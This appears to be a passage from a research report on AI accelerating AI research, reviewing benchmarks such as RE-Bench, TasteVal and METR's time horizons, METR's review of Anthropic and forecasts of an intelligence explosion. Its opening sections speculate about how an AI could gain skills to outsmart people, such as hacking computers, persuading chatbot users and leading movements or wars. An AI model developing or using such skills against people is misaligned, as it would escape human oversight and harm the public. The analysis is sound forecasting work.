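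Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap either, because success often depends on what other people want, which nobody knows until they act. He compares a new superintelligence to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, but his plans are useless within minutes of the start.

That example only partly supports his argument. The game has fixed rules, so an AI could play millions of games against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go and Pluribus did at poker. Reed can't practise that way. But the AI wouldn't know how human players make and break alliances. The argument is therefore stronger for skills that depend on particular people or institutions than for skills whose rules a computer can reproduce.

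Chalmers replies more generally that the AI researcher needs only to be good at creating systems that are good at H, not at H itself, much as a coach can train a faster runner than herself. One such system might be a quick learner that leaves the datacentre knowing little about negotiation and picks it up after a few attempts. Reed anticipates this, asking how anyone could perfect a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But researchers could test how quickly the system learns from games, simulations and historical records it hasn't seen. The learner then wouldn't have to start from nothing, though it might do worse in real situations than its designers expected, because such tests would probably miss some of what makes those situations hard.

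The picture of an isolated datacentre is also partly out of date, because AI companies already have huge numbers of customers, and some of what those customers do can become training data. Many copies of an AI can gather experience at the same time and pool it. A copy that runs a business still has to wait a year for the annual results, but a thousand copies could learn from a thousand businesses in that year.

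Skill at AI research is likely to transfer very unevenly to the skills needed to outsmart people. Breaking into computers is mostly programming, which makes it close to AI research already, so an AI with a runaway lead in AI research would probably learn it quickly. Persuasion needs human listeners, but a popular chatbot has millions of them, and experiments have already made models more persuasive by training them for it. The AI could gain this skill if its developers or users let it learn from its conversations. Leading a political movement or winning a war offers few chances to practise, and each attempt takes months or years in full view of opponents. For these, the AI would have to rely on whatever skill carried over from other tasks, and nobody has measured how much that would be.

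## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

Skill at AI research is much easier to measure than skill at leading a political movement, because researchers can give an AI and a person the same problem and the same computers, then compare the results. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on how good AI is at this work and how fast it is improving. Until recently, forecasters largely had to guess both.

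### RE-Bench in 2024

One of the first careful comparisons was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that METR published in November 2024. One problem was to make GPU code run faster, and another was to predict from small experiments which settings would work best in a much larger training run. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, which either side could divide among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could try solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most when time was short. The experts gained more from each extra hour, probably because they were better at learning from early results.

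The factor of four depends on METR's choice to score the shared starting solution as zero. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now two years out of date. At that time, AI seemed to work faster than people but produce lower-quality work.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

RE-Bench tested two skills together, deciding which experiments to run and writing the code for them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two. The AI under test acts only as a "Researcher", which describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the "Coder", writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and human experts have to work through it too. Being a better programmer therefore gives a model no direct advantage, and differences in scores come mainly from choosing and interpreting experiments.

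The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published a similar task that isn't in the benchmark. The goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score. A researcher has to decide how to filter out spam and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

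Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results, and the best attempt became the human standard. Each attempt, by a person or an AI, could last up to 120 hours and use a single GPU for up to 40 of them.

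The main measure compares how much GPU time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient.

This tests quality because it counts only the time when the GPU is working. A model gets no credit for deciding on an experiment in a second rather than an hour. It also can't gain from running many experiments side by side, since it runs them one at a time on a single GPU. To score well, it has to learn more from each hour of experiments.

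Speed can still help indirectly, because a fast model can think more between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer before its next experiment, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain.

### What TasteVal leaves out

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, measured against the experts' results, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models are getting better at matching an expert's result with less computing much faster than they are getting better at surpassing it. Progress in surpassing experts may matter more for an intelligence explosion.

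The models also won without inventing much. Another AI classified 540 of their final solutions and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive. It may only mean that good use of known methods is enough on these tasks.

The strongest experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

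TasteVal also gives each researcher a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 and an older model fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The experts never attempted this harder version, so their performance on it can't be compared with the models'.

TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers some of this, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores measure agreement with experts rather than correctness, because nobody has carried out all the proposals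 to see which were better.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper, at $282 on average compared with $9,123 for an expert's. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model 32 times and keep the best result, which is easy to identify when a computer can score every attempt.

### Time horizons

TasteVal compares AI with people on a fixed set of problems. METR's time horizons measure how long a task can be before AI usually fails at it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

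A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

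*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, or a little over threefold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

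The people whose times METR uses have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project beforehand. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already works on a project might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner, so an AI with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace that person for 27 hours.

Progress has also made horizons harder to measure. In January 2026, METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needed longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

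Much of the work in AI research has no answer that a computer can check, so longer tasks don't solve the whole problem. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but human time is a poor unit for measuring it, because a person could take longer to design a bad test than a good one.

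### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Such tests don't show how much AI speeds up a real company's research. To find out, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

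Most of the evidence METR found most informative is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and did so to avoid helping other developers. The public evidence is mainly an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

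| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

As with any growth rate for intelligence, "twice as fast" also depends on how the index spaces its scores.

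Another possible explanation for the change is that Anthropic was late in getting the benefit of training models to reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's gain.

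The index alone doesn't rule this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models' scores could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that unreleased models' scores don't fit this pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. METR may have secret evidence against these alternatives, but outsiders can't check it.

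The conclusion is also limited to "well-specified tasks". Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models have no outside tools, and suggests that developers may not have trained for that setting. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare against, so it could have missed an acceleration. If models improve fastest at what companies train them for, the index may exaggerate progress on everything else.

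### AI labour, people and computers

Faster progress isn't in itself evidence that AI is doing the research, because companies also buy more computers and hire more people. But computing power and staff were already growing before October 2025, so they can explain an acceleration only if they started growing faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

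Individual researchers must be getting a much bigger boost than that. Cotra (2026) estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Suppose better software and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total without adding computers any faster, software has to contribute three units, so software progress must triple. If software had contributed two-thirds of the progress to begin with, software progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast.

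Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case researchers' output has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. For a speed-up of two to three times, she gets four to nine times as much output. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate for today to about ten times.

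Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people probably still misjudge how much faster they work with them.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that extra labour helps even when computers are scarce. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that is evidence against the strictest version of the computing bottleneck, in which neither faster work nor better experiments can speed up research without more computers.

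### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released by OpenAI, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text before any further training. The usual measure is log-perplexity, or loss. As the model reads a text it hasn't seen, it gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

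OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing breakthroughs in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

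Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

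The factor of seven exaggerates how much the improvement of models has sped up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but most of its advantage came from later training and from learning to reason, which loss doesn't measure. The old rate therefore understates how fast models were improving before 2026.

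The measurements are also open to doubt, because the sample of code is small and a change in how models divide text into tokens can affect the scores. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely.

Even if the acceleration is real, the loss record doesn't show what caused it, because larger models, more data, new methods and AI assistance can all reduce loss, and the published scores don't separate their effects. The record also contains no human score, so it can't show whether a model has passed people at anything. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the loss doesn't indicate what those abilities will be. At the current rate, models would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

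### Anthropic's threshold

Company safety policies already use a benchmark much narrower than "smarter than humans". Cotra describes the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood from July 2026. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

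Nothing here requires an AI to match any particular person, or to be good at anything except AI research.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a more doubtful private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

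In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended securities filing on 10 November it announced that it had. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had concluded a few days earlier that the observed acceleration was probably already enough.

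METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so the public measurements don't show whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold. Counting expected progress avoids waiting for a clear answer, which might come too late if progress is speeding up. But it makes the decision depend on a company's private forecasts, which are even harder for outsiders to check.

### Forecasts and results

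Some forecasters expected less acceleration than METR has found. In a small pilot study METR published in 2025, the median AI expert gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has become twice as fast, more than two years before that date, and doesn't rule out three times. The estimate covers only one company's progress on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't prove the experts wrong, but 20% now looks low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

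Forecasts of time horizons have been more accurate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

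Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into the AI Futures Project's model. They started from the settings of one of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, and changed only how fast AI's research taste improves. With that change, better taste alone made progress accelerate in 88% of simulations, up from 51%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

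They call these results naive extrapolations because the calculation assumes that choosing problems improves as fast as choosing experiments, and that results from a single GPU carry over to AI companies' huge clusters. In a second model, they found that AI could probably keep accelerating its own progress once it did all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to people, this would happen only under the more optimistic half of the estimates of the benefit from better researchers. If experiments also took more than about 30% of the budget, it wouldn't happen at all.
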